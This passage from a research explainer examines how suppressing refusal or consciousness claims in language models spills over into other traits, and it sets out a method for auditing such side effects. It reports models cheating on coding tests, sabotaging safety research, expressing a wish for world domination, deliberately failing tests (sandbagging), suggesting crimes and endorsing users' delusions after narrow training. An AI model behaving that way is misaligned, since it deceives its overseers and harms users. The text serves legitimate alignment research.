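Every increase was statistically significant except the one for humans. Belief in 13 supernatural or disputed things, such as ghosts, astrology and hypnotism, rose from 1.20 to 1.63 on a scale from 0 to 3. Belief in God rose from 4.58 to 4.81 on a scale from 1 to 6.

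The models' *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people think or want, did not change significantly. Accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points on one test and rose by 0.2 on another. The first test has only 70 questions, so a loss of up to 6 points is within its margin of error. Kim and colleagues report that the first models they examined got worse at theory of mind when claims of consciousness were suppressed, but that this changed as new models came out.

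The researchers identified the refusal behaviour using ordinary harmful requests, mostly for help with misuse. About 98% of these requests attributed no human qualities to machines, so the link between refusal and minds can't come from the choice of requests.

To look for that link inside a model, Kim and colleagues compared the pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B. They found a safety direction, which separates refusals from compliant answers, and a mind-attribution direction, which separates statements that animals, machines or natural things have minds from statements that they do not. The angle between these directions, averaged over the model's layers, was 100° in the pre-trained version and 110° in the instruction-tuned version. The angle between the safety direction and a theory-of-mind direction was 86° in both.

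At 90°, movement along one direction has no effect along the other. At 110°, an activation that moves towards attributing minds also moves away from refusal, by about a third as much. Kim and colleagues conclude that training made the model represent the attribution of minds as if it were unsafe compliance. They repeated the comparison with physical qualities, such as a robot's durability, and that angle did not change significantly. So the change in the angle for minds was not just a result of the model learning to deny things, or of the subjects in the questions.

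About half of the opposition existed before instruction tuning, which lowered the cosine from −0.17 (an angle of 100°) to −0.34 (110°). The size of the change also depends on the layer. In an earlier version of the study, *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026), the angle in the last layer widened from 97° to 122°, and the theory-of-mind angle there narrowed from 85° to 77°.

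### Three very different models

The models differ widely, which the averages don't show. The table shows each model's scores before and after the researchers disabled refusal. The scores for the model itself are averages across five questions.

| Subject | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 4.7 → 6.0 | 1.6 → 7.6 | 0.0 → 0.8 | – |
| Chatbots | 5.65 → 6.41 | 0.75 → 4.54 | 0.83 → 2.16 | 2.57 |
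| Technology | 4.84 → 5.78 | 0.82 → 3.81 | 0.01 → 1.25 | 1.86 |
| Animals | 6.23 → 6.63 | 3.02 → 5.99 | 2.92 → 4.12 | 6.25 |
| Humans | 6.91 → 7.27 | 6.64 → 7.96 | 7.72 → 7.77 | – |

Gemma-2-2B accounts for about three quarters of the average rise in what the models attributed to themselves and about two thirds of the average rise in what they attributed to animals. Both also rose in the other two models, but much less.

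The original models' average scores matched people's for chatbots and technology, but only because Llama scored both about 3 points higher than people did and the two Gemma models scored them lower. The average was clearly lower than people's only for animals, and that gap came entirely from the Gemma models, since Llama's score was almost the same as people's. Llama had also been through safety training, so such training doesn't always make a model underrate animals.

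The internal evidence also comes only from Llama. Llama's ratings of animals rose by only 0.4 points when the researchers disabled refusal, so the change in angle was measured in the model whose behaviour towards animals changed least. Repeating the measurement in Gemma-2-2B would show whether a larger change in behaviour goes with a larger change in angle.

The evidence that ratings of humans stayed the same is weaker than it appears from the averages. These ratings rose by 1.3 points in Gemma-2-2B, and the 95% interval for the average change runs from −0.5 to +1.5. In the earlier version of the study, the increase was borderline significant, though clearly smaller than for the other subjects. Ratings of humans also started at about 7, so they had less room to rise.

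All three models are small and old by current standards. In Live Science's *Google scientists removed a critical 'consciousness safeguard' from AI models*, Nell Watson, an AI researcher at Singularity University, said the results matched her own observations but that developers may tune frontier models quite differently.

### What disabling refusal can't show

A model with its refusal behaviour disabled is an imperfect substitute for one that never learned to refuse, because it keeps everything else it learned during instruction tuning, including how to follow instructions and how to talk about itself. Developers may also have trained it directly to deny being conscious. If those denials use some of the same internal mechanisms as refusals, disabling refusal would weaken them even if learning to refuse help with crimes had never affected the model's statements about minds.

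A purely pre-trained model is also an imperfect comparison. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) tested Olmo-3-7B-Base, which has had no instruction tuning. The model refused 38.2% of unsafe prompts when the researchers started its answers with a particular token, presumably because its pre-training data already contained refusals.

Disabling refusal could also make a model less decisive, or more inclined to agree with whatever a question suggests. Either change would look like stronger belief on all the questions about minds and the supernatural. The supernatural scores fit this explanation fairly well. The number of averages between 1.3 and 1.7, close to the midpoint of 1.5, rose from two of 13 to 11 when refusal was disabled. The average for vampires rose from 0.84 to 1.53 and the one for witches from 0.89 to 1.62, while hypnotism, which initially had the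 highest score, rose only from 1.82 to 2.00.

Indecision can't explain two of the results. It would have lowered the score for hypnotism, and it would not have raised Gemma-2-2B's ratings of itself from 1.6 to 7.6, far above the midpoint of 5. A tendency to agree could explain both. A researcher could test for it by asking the same models to rate physical qualities, such as the durability of a television, and checking whether those ratings also rise when refusal is disabled.

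Kim and colleagues tried to isolate the role of consciousness with a second experiment. They left refusal intact and shifted the model's activations along a direction that separates claims of being conscious from denials. The same ratings rose about twice as much as in the first experiment, which suggests that a model's statements about itself are connected with its statements about other things. But the researchers acknowledge they have not shown that one causes the other.

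The push was also very imprecise. It raised the average rating for technology to 6.82, almost as high as the 7.11 for humans, whereas people had rated technology 1.86. Accuracy on one of the theory-of-mind tests fell significantly, by 6.8 points, although Kim and colleagues conclude that theory-of-mind abilities stayed intact.

The models also answered 95 questions about religion, values, feelings, hope and freedom from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. Both interventions brought the models' answers closer to people's. The KL divergence between the two sets of answers fell by 0.31 with refusal disabled and by 0.83 with the push towards consciousness.

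However, a model can score well on this measure by being undecided. If 60% of people answer yes to a question, a model that answers yes 99% of the time has a divergence of 1.18 from them, while a model that answers at random has a divergence of 0.02. On a scale from −1 (no) to +1 (yes), the models' average answer about life after death moved from −0.73 to −0.07 when the researchers disabled refusal. The new average is closer to the human average of +0.61, but a model with no view would also average about 0. The average answer about God moved from +0.03 to +0.33, which looks more like a real change towards the human average of +0.58.

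The fairest test would give several copies of one pre-trained model the same instruction tuning. One copy would also learn to refuse harmful requests, a second would learn to deny being conscious, and a third would learn neither. If the first copy rated animals lower than the third did, refusal training would be responsible. If only the second did, the cause would be the training to deny consciousness. Both copies could also change if either kind of training shifted the model's whole persona.

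### Personality and opinions before and after training

Questionnaires may also overstate how far training changes a model, because training can change its answers to direct questions without changing its behavior elsewhere. Hofmann and colleagues found that training with human feedback improved models' overt racial stereotypes but not their covert ones.

Similarly, a model that gives cows a low score for having intentions might still account for their suffering when advising a farmer. Winnie Street and Geoff Keeling, two of the researchers behind the consciousness study, told Live Science that the effects on models' decisions need further study.

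*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) measured three negative personality traits (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy) in models pre-trained on different data, including one set with added synthetic examples of misaligned AI. Post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pre-training) removed most of the differences between the models. Psychopathy scores stayed somewhat higher in two of them, but the results were inconclusive. Instructing the models to be helpful, honest and harmless assistants lowered all three traits. Post-training can therefore change personality considerably, but these results don't isolate the effect of refusal training, which is only one part of post-training.

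*PERSONA* (2026) provides indirect evidence about which traits safety training affects. The researchers pushed an aligned model's activations along directions for different personality traits and scored the results from 0 to 100. The score for an antisocial trait rose only from 7.7 to 12.6, while carelessness rose by 81 points and nervousness by about 33. The paper attributes the difference to safety training, which opposes antisocial behaviour directly, but the direction used for the antisocial trait may have been less effective. If the same push raised the antisocial score sharply in the model's pre-trained version, safety training would be the likely explanation.

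## Why a narrow change can move the whole persona

When Anthropic trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, the model also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* reports that the desire for world domination disappeared when the researchers explicitly asked for the cheating in the training prompts. The model learned to cheat in both cases, so cheating alone can't explain the other changes.

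A narrow change may move the whole persona because the model treats each training example as evidence about the character who is speaking. A character who cheats unprompted may well be dishonest in other ways. Cheating is weaker evidence of dishonesty when the user asked for it, because the character is only following instructions.

### Training examples as evidence about a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops this explanation from earlier ideas. To predict the next line of a novel or a forum argument, a model has to work out what a particular kind of person would say, so during pre-training it learns which traits usually go together. Pre-training alone doesn't determine whether the Assistant, the character whose lines the model writes in a dialogue with a user, is helpful, rude or manipulative.

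Post-training narrows the possibilities. In the formal statement of *the persona selection model*, each training example adds weight to the characters who would have answered that way and takes weight from the others. If training followed Bayes' rule exactly, the update would be

new weight of a character ∝ old weight × probability that the character would give this answer.

The characters that gain weight also bring their other traits, including some that never appeared in the training examples.

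Suppose a model gives a weight of 70% to a warm Assistant and 30% to a curt one, and a company trains it on medical answers without jokes. The warm character would leave out jokes in 50% of such answers, and the curt one in 95%. Each example multiplies a character's weight by its chance of leaving out jokes. After one example, the results are 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.350 and 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285, so the warm character's share falls to 55%. After five examples it is 9%, and the model has become curt about recipes too, although it was trained only on medical answers. If the training prompts had included an instruction to leave out jokes, both characters would have done so about equally often, and the weights would hardly have changed.

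For any trait b, the change in its average after one example is

change = Cov(b, L) / E[L],

where L is each character's probability of giving the training answer, and the covariance and average use the old weights. This is the formula that Shapira and colleagues proved for rewards, with characters in place of outputs. In the example, −0.0945 / 0.635 = −0.149, which is the fall from 70% to 55%.

Marks and colleagues think it is too strong to say that fine-tuning only reweights characters. Models also learn new skills after pre-training, and the Assistant's character can vary with the context.

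Suppose a developer wants to stop a model from revealing its system prompt. The developer could train it to say "I do not have a system prompt" or to say that it can't disclose the prompt. Both answers keep the prompt secret, but the first is a lie. Marks and colleagues predict that training the model to give the first answer would make it more willing to lie about other things, though they report no experiment that compares the two.

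After researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it sometimes answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, saying for example that the United States had 38 states. A writer who used those bird names might well have lived at that time, even though the names don't logically imply anything about the number of states.

One pattern of activity inside Claude Opus 4.5 appears both when the model fails to reveal something it knows and when it reads stories about characters who conceal their thoughts. This also suggests that the model represents the Assistant partly with concepts it learned from other characters. Marks and colleagues caution that researchers may simply find these reused concepts easier to interpret than concepts that models learn later.

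### Rival explanations

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant's character explains, and they describe a range of views. In the "operating system" view, the network only simulates characters, and any goals belong to those characters. In the "shoggoth" view, the network has its own goals and the Assistant is a mask. In the "router" view, which lies between these two, post-training could create a simple mechanism for choosing characters, such as one that switches to whichever character keeps the user engaged.

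An experiment with coin flips suggests that post-training can affect the text a model writes for the user as well as for the Assistant. The researchers wrote a user's message in which heads would lead to a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers and tails to a harmful one. When the model continued the user's message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, the pre-trained model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

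Two simpler explanations of spillover don't assume that the model has a character. One is that a model may use the same internal direction for several behaviours. If a single direction controls refusals about hacking, weapons and insults, weakening it to reduce refusals about hacking will also reduce the others. The other is that refusal is a shallow habit, which developers can remove without affecting the model's other values.

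The explanations predict different side effects. If shared directions cause the spillover, it should be largest between topics that overlap in the model's activations. If refusal is a shallow habit, removing it should change little else. If the model infers a character, the same behaviour should have different side effects depending on what it implies about the speaker, as happened when Anthropic asked the model to cheat. But a model may represent a character as a direction, so evidence for a shared direction doesn't rule out a persona. Either could explain Kim and colleagues' results on animals and ghosts, for example.

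### Training a model to stop refusing

Some developers train versions of their models to comply with every request, often to measure dangerous abilities that a normal model would refuse to demonstrate. The target concept is refusal. In 2026, researchers tested five of these *helpful-only* models. Three were versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and two were based on Qwen models.

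The side effects varied widely. Jinx, a version of Qwen3-32B, was often severely *misaligned*, showing goals or values its developers and users would not want. It suggested crimes in answer to open-ended questions and expressed a desire for world domination. The helpful-only Sonnet 4 was misaligned much less often, and usually expressed a desire for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better. Most of the five models also endorsed users' delusions, a form of sycophancy, and most kept helping with harmful requests even after they were instructed to refuse.

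The developers of these models have not published their training methods, so the researchers also trained their own versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models to comply with harmful requests. Many of the same problems appeared, and misalignment generally grew as training continued. When the researchers used the same amount of harmless data instead, the models still rarely complied with harmful requests and showed no severe misalignment. Fine-tuning alone therefore doesn't explain the worst effects.

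Helpful-only training also made models less warm. The researchers wrote messages in which a user mentioned a breakup or a death and then asked about something else. Standard models almost always expressed sympathy before answering, while many helpful-only models answered the question without acknowledging the loss. A model can comply with requests and still express sympathy, so this is a clear case of co-suppression.

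Other results support the idea that compliance is a shallow habit. Jinx and the helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often expressed regret when a user asked about a harmful answer they had just given. If training had replaced their whole character with one that approved of such answers, the models should have defended what they wrote. They seem to have learned to comply while keeping some of the values that had made them refuse.

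The tone of the training answers may matter as much as their content. Another researcher reported, from a week of informal experiments, that training on plain answers to harmful requests caused much less misalignment than training on openly obedient or enthusiastic ones. The persona account predicts this, because enthusiasm about a harmful request suggests a worse character than a neutral reply does. A shared refusal direction would not obviously explain it, because both kinds of answer train the model not to refuse.

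Removing refusals can also reveal an attribute the model already had. The researchers compared Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with a version whose refusal behaviour had been disabled, asking both about subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. Both models reasoned before answering.

| | Refused | Gave a pro-government answer | Pro-government share of the questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
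| Original model | 21.0% | 72.5% | 92% |
| Refusal disabled | 0% | 96.5% | 96.5% |

Pro-government answers rose by 24 percentage points, but most of the increase came from questions that the original model refused. Pro-government answers already made up 92% of the answers the original model gave, so the rise does not show strong amplification. When the models answered without reasoning first, the pro-government share of answered questions fell from 99% to 91.5%.

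To repair the side effects, the researchers wrote a description of a coherent helpful-only character and trained models on conversations about it. They also trained some of the models on invented documents based on the description. The models still complied with harmful requests, but they were less misaligned, expressed less regret and were more likely to refuse when instructed to. Compliance can therefore be separated from misalignment, as the persona account suggests. The test is imperfect, though, because several of the improved behaviours had to be specified in the training and did not simply follow from a better character.

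The models still often endorsed delusions. Those trained on the documents also deliberately failed arithmetic tests more often than the other models when a high score threatened a goal. They were still less warm, although instructing them to be compassionate restored some of the sympathy.

### Removing refusal on one topic

In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) tried to remove refusals on a single topic from two small open models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The topic was cybersecurity in one experiment and public safety in another. The researchers trained each model to make its own refusals on that topic less likely, without showing it any harmful answers, and then measured refusals on seven topics.

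The table shows the percentage of prompts that each model refused in the public safety experiment. The "retain set" columns are for models also trained on refusals from the other topics and on ordinary harmless instructions.

| Prompts | Mistral, before | After | With retain set | Qwen, before | After | With retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety (target) | 94.0 | 36.6 | 40.9 | 98.0 | 18.3 | 16.1 |
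| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 10.0 | 69.5 | 93.0 | 13.0 | 55.0 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 | 100.0 | 62.0 | 70.0 |
| Toxicity | 100.0 | 96.5 | 94.0 | 100.0 | 71.0 | 83.0 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 16.7 | 26.0 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 37.5 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 9.5 | 18.0 | 32.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 35.0 | 7.0 | 12.3 |
| Harmless prompts | 42.0 | 34.5 | 38.0 | 51.5 | 10.5 | 18.0 |

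In both models, refusals on cybersecurity fell by about as many percentage points as refusals on the target topic. The effect was much narrower when cybersecurity was the target. Mistral's refusals on cybersecurity fell from 67% to 6% and its refusals on public safety from 94% to 64%, but no other topic changed by more than 7 points. In Qwen, the largest change outside cybersecurity was about 10 points.

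Before this training, Mushtaq and colleagues computed a direction for each target topic in an early layer of Mistral and measured how well prompts on other topics aligned with it. The cybersecurity direction aligned best with public safety prompts, while the public safety direction overlapped with every topic. The spillover followed the same pattern. However, two target topics are too few to establish a general relationship. GPT-3.5 had also sorted the public safety prompts out of broad collections of harmful requests, so some may have belonged to other topics.

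The paper describes the spillover as a form of misalignment, but its tests counted only refusals and did not check whether the models had become malicious. Qwen also stopped refusing most of the harmless prompts it used to refuse, which is an improvement. Weakening a shared refusal direction should reduce refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, so a change of character isn't needed to explain these results.

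The retain set helped unevenly. In Mistral, it restored all the lost refusals on cybersecurity but only 17 of the 57 points lost on bias. In Qwen, it restored 42 of 80 points on cybersecurity and 8 of 38 on bias. Combining a retain set with ordinary fine-tuning on compliant answers preserved more refusals, leaving those on bias at 96% in Mistral and 85% in Qwen, but Qwen's score on a general knowledge test fell from 71.7% to 63.0%. The retain set covered the topics the researchers tested, so the results don't show how well it would protect a topic it left out.

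### An internal feature for morally questionable characters

The most direct evidence of a persona inside a model comes from research on *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it misaligned in unrelated situations. These researchers taught models to behave badly and did not suppress anything, so their results can show how a narrow change spreads through a model, but not how often suppression does this.

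OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes versions of GPT-4o trained to give wrong answers in one field. When a user asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the original model's suggestions included freelance work and selling valuables. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, it suggested robbing a bank. Training on correct answers did not cause misalignment.

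To find out what had changed, the researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks activations down into many features, each corresponding to a direction, with only a few active at a time. They trained the autoencoder on the base model to find features from pre-training. One feature became notably more active after training the model on wrong answers than after training it on correct ones. In the pre-training documents, this feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a Nazi war criminal and a villain in a story.

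Adding this feature's direction to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, though some were incoherent. Subtracting it from misaligned models' activations made them less misaligned. This removed almost all the misalignment in a model trained on insecure code but worked less well in one trained on bad legal information, so other features must contribute. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) reports that the feature can be used to predict whether a model will be misaligned.

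After further training on only 120 examples of secure code, the model trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers in OpenAI's test. This quick recovery makes sense if the insecure code had only given more weight to a character the model could already produce. But a shallow habit might disappear just as quickly, so the speed of recovery doesn't show which explanation is right.

Refusal training seems to protect somewhat against misalignment. OpenAI rewarded two versions of its reasoning model o3-mini for giving wrong information or insecure code, and the helpful-only version became more misaligned than the version with refusal training. Similarly, the 2026 study of helpful-only models found that training a base model to comply often caused more misalignment than giving the same training to a model that had already learned to be harmless. In the persona account, earlier safety training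 has already given decent characters most of the probability, so it takes more contrary evidence to displace them.

However, training on harmless data can also make a model more misaligned, so such data is not always a neutral comparison. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that OpenAI's internal helpful-only version of GPT-4o sometimes recommended suicide to users unprompted, and that fine-tuning on harmless human data made this more frequent. Even the standard GPT-4o became mildly incoherent and misaligned after 5 to 10 steps of training on such data. A researcher measuring the effect of suppression may therefore need several kinds of harmless data to estimate how much a model would have changed anyway.

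### Training on personality alone

If a model's safety depends on its persona, then changing its personality should change how it handles harmful requests. Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, using 66 statements from personality questionnaires. They trained the language model Qwen3-8B to answer statements such as "I insult people" with "I do not agree with this statement". During training, they altered the model's activations to push it towards agreeing, and the model learned to disagree anyway. None of the training examples contained a harmful request or a refusal.

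The trained model complied with almost no harmful requests, whether users asked directly or tried one of five ways around its safeguards. Its scores on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and factual accuracy stayed about the same. On Mistral 7B, the same method reduced harmful compliance by an average of 82%. But the method also made Qwen3-8B refuse more harmless prompts that looked harmful (66%, up from 53%). A standard method that used thousands of explicit refusals raised this figure to 99% at a similar level of safety.

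The control experiments make it less clear that these results support the persona account. In one, Merzouk and colleagues reversed the answers, so that the model learned to agree that it insults people and to disagree that it loves to help others. On the persona account, this should have made the model more willing to do harm, but its compliance with harmful requests eventually fell to a low level. Compliance also fell when the researchers shuffled the answers, and when they used statements about traits unrelated to safety, such as an interest in art.

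All of these controls severely damaged the model's general abilities. Once each version complied with no more than 5% of harmful requests, the main version scored at least 19% higher on a knowledge test than any of the others. The choice of traits therefore affected how much ability the model lost in becoming safer, but the safety gain didn't depend on teaching a good character. Some of the gain may come from the training procedure, or from damage that leaves a model unable to give useful help of any kind.

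The model might also have learned to object to things in general, because the correct answer to every statement in the main version was to disagree. That can't be the whole explanation, since versions that also trained the model to agree with desirable statements reduced harmful compliance about as much. Merzouk and colleagues suggest comparing the direction for disagreeing with undesirable traits to the direction for refusing harmful requests. If the two were nearly the same, a shared direction could explain much of the result without a persona.

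### Does suppressing an emotion remove it or hide it?

According to *the persona selection model*, training a language model to deny having emotions could make it less honest in general. If a generally warm person denied having any emotions, we would probably suspect that they were hiding them. The model could learn from its training that the Assistant is hiding emotions in the same way. Training it to always respond eagerly to rude users might have a similar effect.

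*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) shows that such a hidden state could matter in practice. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters with each of 171 emotions, and used these to find a direction for each emotion in the model's activations. The directions describe how the model represents emotions and don't show that it feels anything. The researchers then gave the model programming tasks whose tests it could not pass honestly. As they changed the activations from strongly against desperation to strongly towards it, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70%. In some cases, the model's reasoning showed no sign of desperation.

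Anthropic's summary of this research, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), warns that training against emotional expression may leave the internal representations in place and teach a model to mask them. The experiments show that a representation can influence behaviour without appearing in the text. They do not show that training would cause this, because the researchers added the desperation artificially.

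In the same experiments, pushing the model towards happy, loving or calm states made it more sycophantic, while pushing it away from them made it less sycophantic but harsher. In one example, a user claimed that their paintings predicted the future. Increasing the loving direction made the model encourage this belief, and reducing the direction made it reject the belief more bluntly than usual. A developer who suppressed warmth to reduce sycophancy could therefore make the model harsher.

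Anthropic's post-training may have had a mild effect of this kind. Compared with its pre-trained version, Sonnet 4.5 had more activity along directions such as brooding and gloomy, and less along playful and enthusiastic. The shift was very similar for neutral and emotionally difficult prompts (correlation 0.90). Sofroniew and colleagues suggest the shift may reflect training against both excessive enthusiasm and hostility, but they did not test each part of the training separately.

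In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) tested whether training removes an emotion or hides it. Google's Gemma 3 27B often expressed despair after users repeatedly rejected its answers. Another model rated the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10, and 35% of Gemma's replies scored 5 or higher. The researchers then trained Gemma to prefer the calm reply to the frustrated one in 280 pairs of replies to number puzzles. The share of replies scoring 5 or higher fell to 0.3%, including on questions unrelated to puzzles. Gemma's scores for mathematics, reasoning and emotional understanding did not fall.

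Two results suggest that the training did more than hide the frustration. The training worked almost as well when the researchers changed only layers 30 to 35, but not when they changed only layers from 40 onwards. If the model had only learned to censor its wording, changing the later layers should have been enough. A measure of emotion in the central layers also fell, even when the trained model processed highly frustrated text. In the 2026 study of helpful-only models, probes likewise detected no strong negative emotions during calm, harmful answers, although guilt and desperation were somewhat more active than during harmless ones.

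The training did not remove Gemma's ability to express despair. When Soligo and colleagues had it continue replies that were already extremely frustrated, 38% of the continuations still scored 5 or higher, about the same share as for the pre-trained model. The researchers warn that a more capable model might be better at hiding an emotion than Gemma, whose worst replies were incoherent.

A newer technique could help measure how much of the tendency to express distress remains. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trained models to express distress while limiting how many parameters could change. Training only 15 to 25% of the parameters in a small added network made the original Gemma express as much distress as training all of them did. Qwen and OLMo, another open model, needed a larger share. Applying this test to the version of Gemma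 that Soligo and colleagues trained to be calm would show whether its distress is still unusually easy to bring back.

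## How to detect spillover

To find out what else a suppression changed, a developer has to test the model before and after on attributes other than the target. Two scores alone can mislead, because any further training moves some scores and a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. A careful audit has six steps:

1. List the attributes correlated with the target concept in the training data, in the labels or rewards, and in the model's internal representation.
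2. Decide which changes are acceptable and how large any other change must be to matter.
3. Test the original and suppressed models on the same prompts, with the same settings and random seeds.
4. Train a control copy on the same amount of unrelated data, and test it in the same way.
5. Repeat the suppression at several strengths, with several training runs at each.
6. Search the outputs for differences that nobody listed.

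### Choosing what to measure

An auditor can count how often an attribute appears in the data with and without the target, as OpenAI did with words in captions. To check the labels, the auditor can compare how often annotators or reward models penalise harmless examples with and without the attribute. To check the representation, auditors commonly measure the cosine similarity between the directions for the target and the attribute.

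The cosine predicts spillover only weakly. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) found that it explained at most 19% of the variance in the side effects of *steering*, which adds a multiple of a direction to a model's activations to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. They looked for a direction for each of 67 behaviours in three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. If a direction reliably changed its own behaviour, they applied it at five strengths on 96 prompts, and another language model rated every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

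The cosine similarity between two behaviours' steering vectors can't fully predict spillover, partly because it is the same in both directions, while side effects can differ. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26% of cases.

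Ong and colleagues got better forecasts by learning, from the unsteered model, how a change in one layer affects later layers, and then using probes to estimate which behaviours would change. In 68 to 78% of the cases it flagged, this method correctly predicted whether a major side effect would be an increase or a decrease. That is accurate enough to help choose what to test, but the tests are still necessary.

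An auditor should measure detail and initiative whatever concept is being suppressed, because a single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in side effects in all three models. The pattern ranged from answers becoming terser to answers becoming more detailed and showing more initiative.

The tests must also be able to show a change. In *PERSONA*, traits such as dependability already scored near the top of the scale before any steering, so a test could hardly show amplification. Coding questions also won't reveal that a model has stopped comforting people, so Ong and colleagues used six kinds of prompt, including angry complaints and requests for fiction.

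### Making the comparison fair

With an image generator, using the same seed gives both models the same starting noise. With a language model, the two texts diverge once one token differs, so a shared seed removes less of the randomness. Drawing several answers to each prompt and averaging their scores helps more. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the noise in a model's answers from the noise due to the choice of questions, and this averaging reduces only the noise in the answers.

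The control copy shows how much the model would have changed without the suppression. If warmth falls by 12 points in the suppressed model and by 5 in the control, only 7 points are due to the suppression. The best control differs from the real training in only one respect. Suppose a developer trains a model to leave jokes out of medical answers. The developer could train the control on the same medical questions with the original model's answers, including the jokes.

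Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) used a control of this kind in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They trained four open models on dangerous advice about extreme sports, and copies of those models on harmless answers to the same questions. The harmless training moved the measured activations 72% as far as the dangerous training did in Llama, and 65% as far in Qwen. But the models trained on harmless answers gave misaligned replies to other questions at most 0.46% of the time, compared with 7.4 to 26.4% for the models trained on dangerous advice. Without the control, the distance the activations moved would have looked like evidence of harm.

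The control for an edit that adds or removes a direction is the same edit with a random direction of the same size. In the study by Ong and colleagues, random directions changed ratings by about 0.007 points, while the median significant side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points.

Varying the strength gives further evidence. For each prompt, Ong and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores:

slope = Σ (α − ᾱ) · s / Σ (α − ᾱ)²,

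where α is the strength, ᾱ is the average strength, and s is the attribute's score. If warmth scores 3.0, 2.9, 2.7, 2.6 and 2.3 at strengths 0 to 4, the slope is −1.7 / 10 = −0.17 points per step. A steady decline like this is hard to put down to one unlucky run. However, stronger edits also do more general damage, so Ong and colleagues kept to strengths at which the text did not break down. A change that appears only beyond that range says little about the attribute.

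Each training run also ends in a slightly different model, and adding test questions can't average that out. Only more runs can.

### Telling the kinds of change apart

The pattern across several measurements usually identifies the kind of change.

| | Attribute correlated with the target | Unrelated attributes | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-suppression | Falls more than in the control | As in the control | As in the control |
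| Amplification | Rises more than in the control | As in the control | As in the control |
| General damage | Handled worse than in the control | Handled worse too | Falls more than in the control |
| Drift | As in the control | As in the control | As in the control |

General damage to a model can look like amplification if incoherent answers are left out of the count. Suppose the original model gives 90 coherent answers to 100 prompts, 45 of them formal, and the suppressed model gives 60, of which 36 are formal. Formal answers have fallen from 45% to 36% of all answers but risen from 50% to 60% of the coherent ones. The auditor can check for amplification by comparing the models only on prompts that both answered coherently. If there are 58 of these, with 35 formal answers from each model, formality hasn't grown. Most of the prompts that the suppressed model no longer answers coherently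 used to get informal answers.

Frequency also can't show whether a model relies more on an attribute after the suppression. To test this, the auditor has to change only that attribute in the input and measure how much the output changes, both before and after the suppression. The spuriousness score is a substitute when nobody can change the attribute, as with an author's race.

Steering sometimes changes another attribute more than the target. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), a direction meant to control persistence changed a measure of persistence by 0.52 standard deviations and a measure of autonomy by 1.29. A developer who measured only persistence would think the direction had worked as intended.

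### How many test items are enough

Chand and colleagues had 78 items for measuring religious bias. If a model prefers the stereotyped sentence in half of them, the standard error of its score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 78) = 0.057, or 5.7 points.

With a standard error of 5.7 points, the 95% interval runs from about 39 to 61. If the auditor used a different set of 78 questions after the suppression, the standard error of the difference would be √2 × 5.7 = 8.0 points, and a shift would have to exceed about 16 points to be statistically significant.

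Using the same questions both times helps because the two scores then share most of their noise:

Var(after − before) = Var(after) + Var(before) − 2 · Cov(after, before).

An item that favours the stereotype in one model usually does so in the other, so the covariance is large. Only the items on which the model's preference flips are informative. If eight flip, six towards the stereotype and two away from it, the score rises by 4/78, or 5.1 points. But if each flip were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur 29% of the time. The smallest significant shift is 7.7 points, which occurs when six items flip, all in the same direction.

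A test may easily miss a real shift, even one that would be significant if it appeared in the results. *Power* is the probability that a test detects a real change of a given size, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating the smallest detectable change before deciding whether a test is worth running. The table gives this smallest change for the four categories that Chand and colleagues used, with 80% power and a 5% significance threshold. The last column assumes that a fifth of the items flip.

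| Category | Items | Standard error at 50% | Detectable shift, different questions | Detectable shift, same questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 78 | 5.7 | 22.4 | 14.0 |
| Gender | 242 | 3.2 | 12.7 | 8.0 |
| Profession | 827 | 1.7 | 6.9 | 4.4 |
| Race | 976 | 1.6 | 6.3 | 4.0 |

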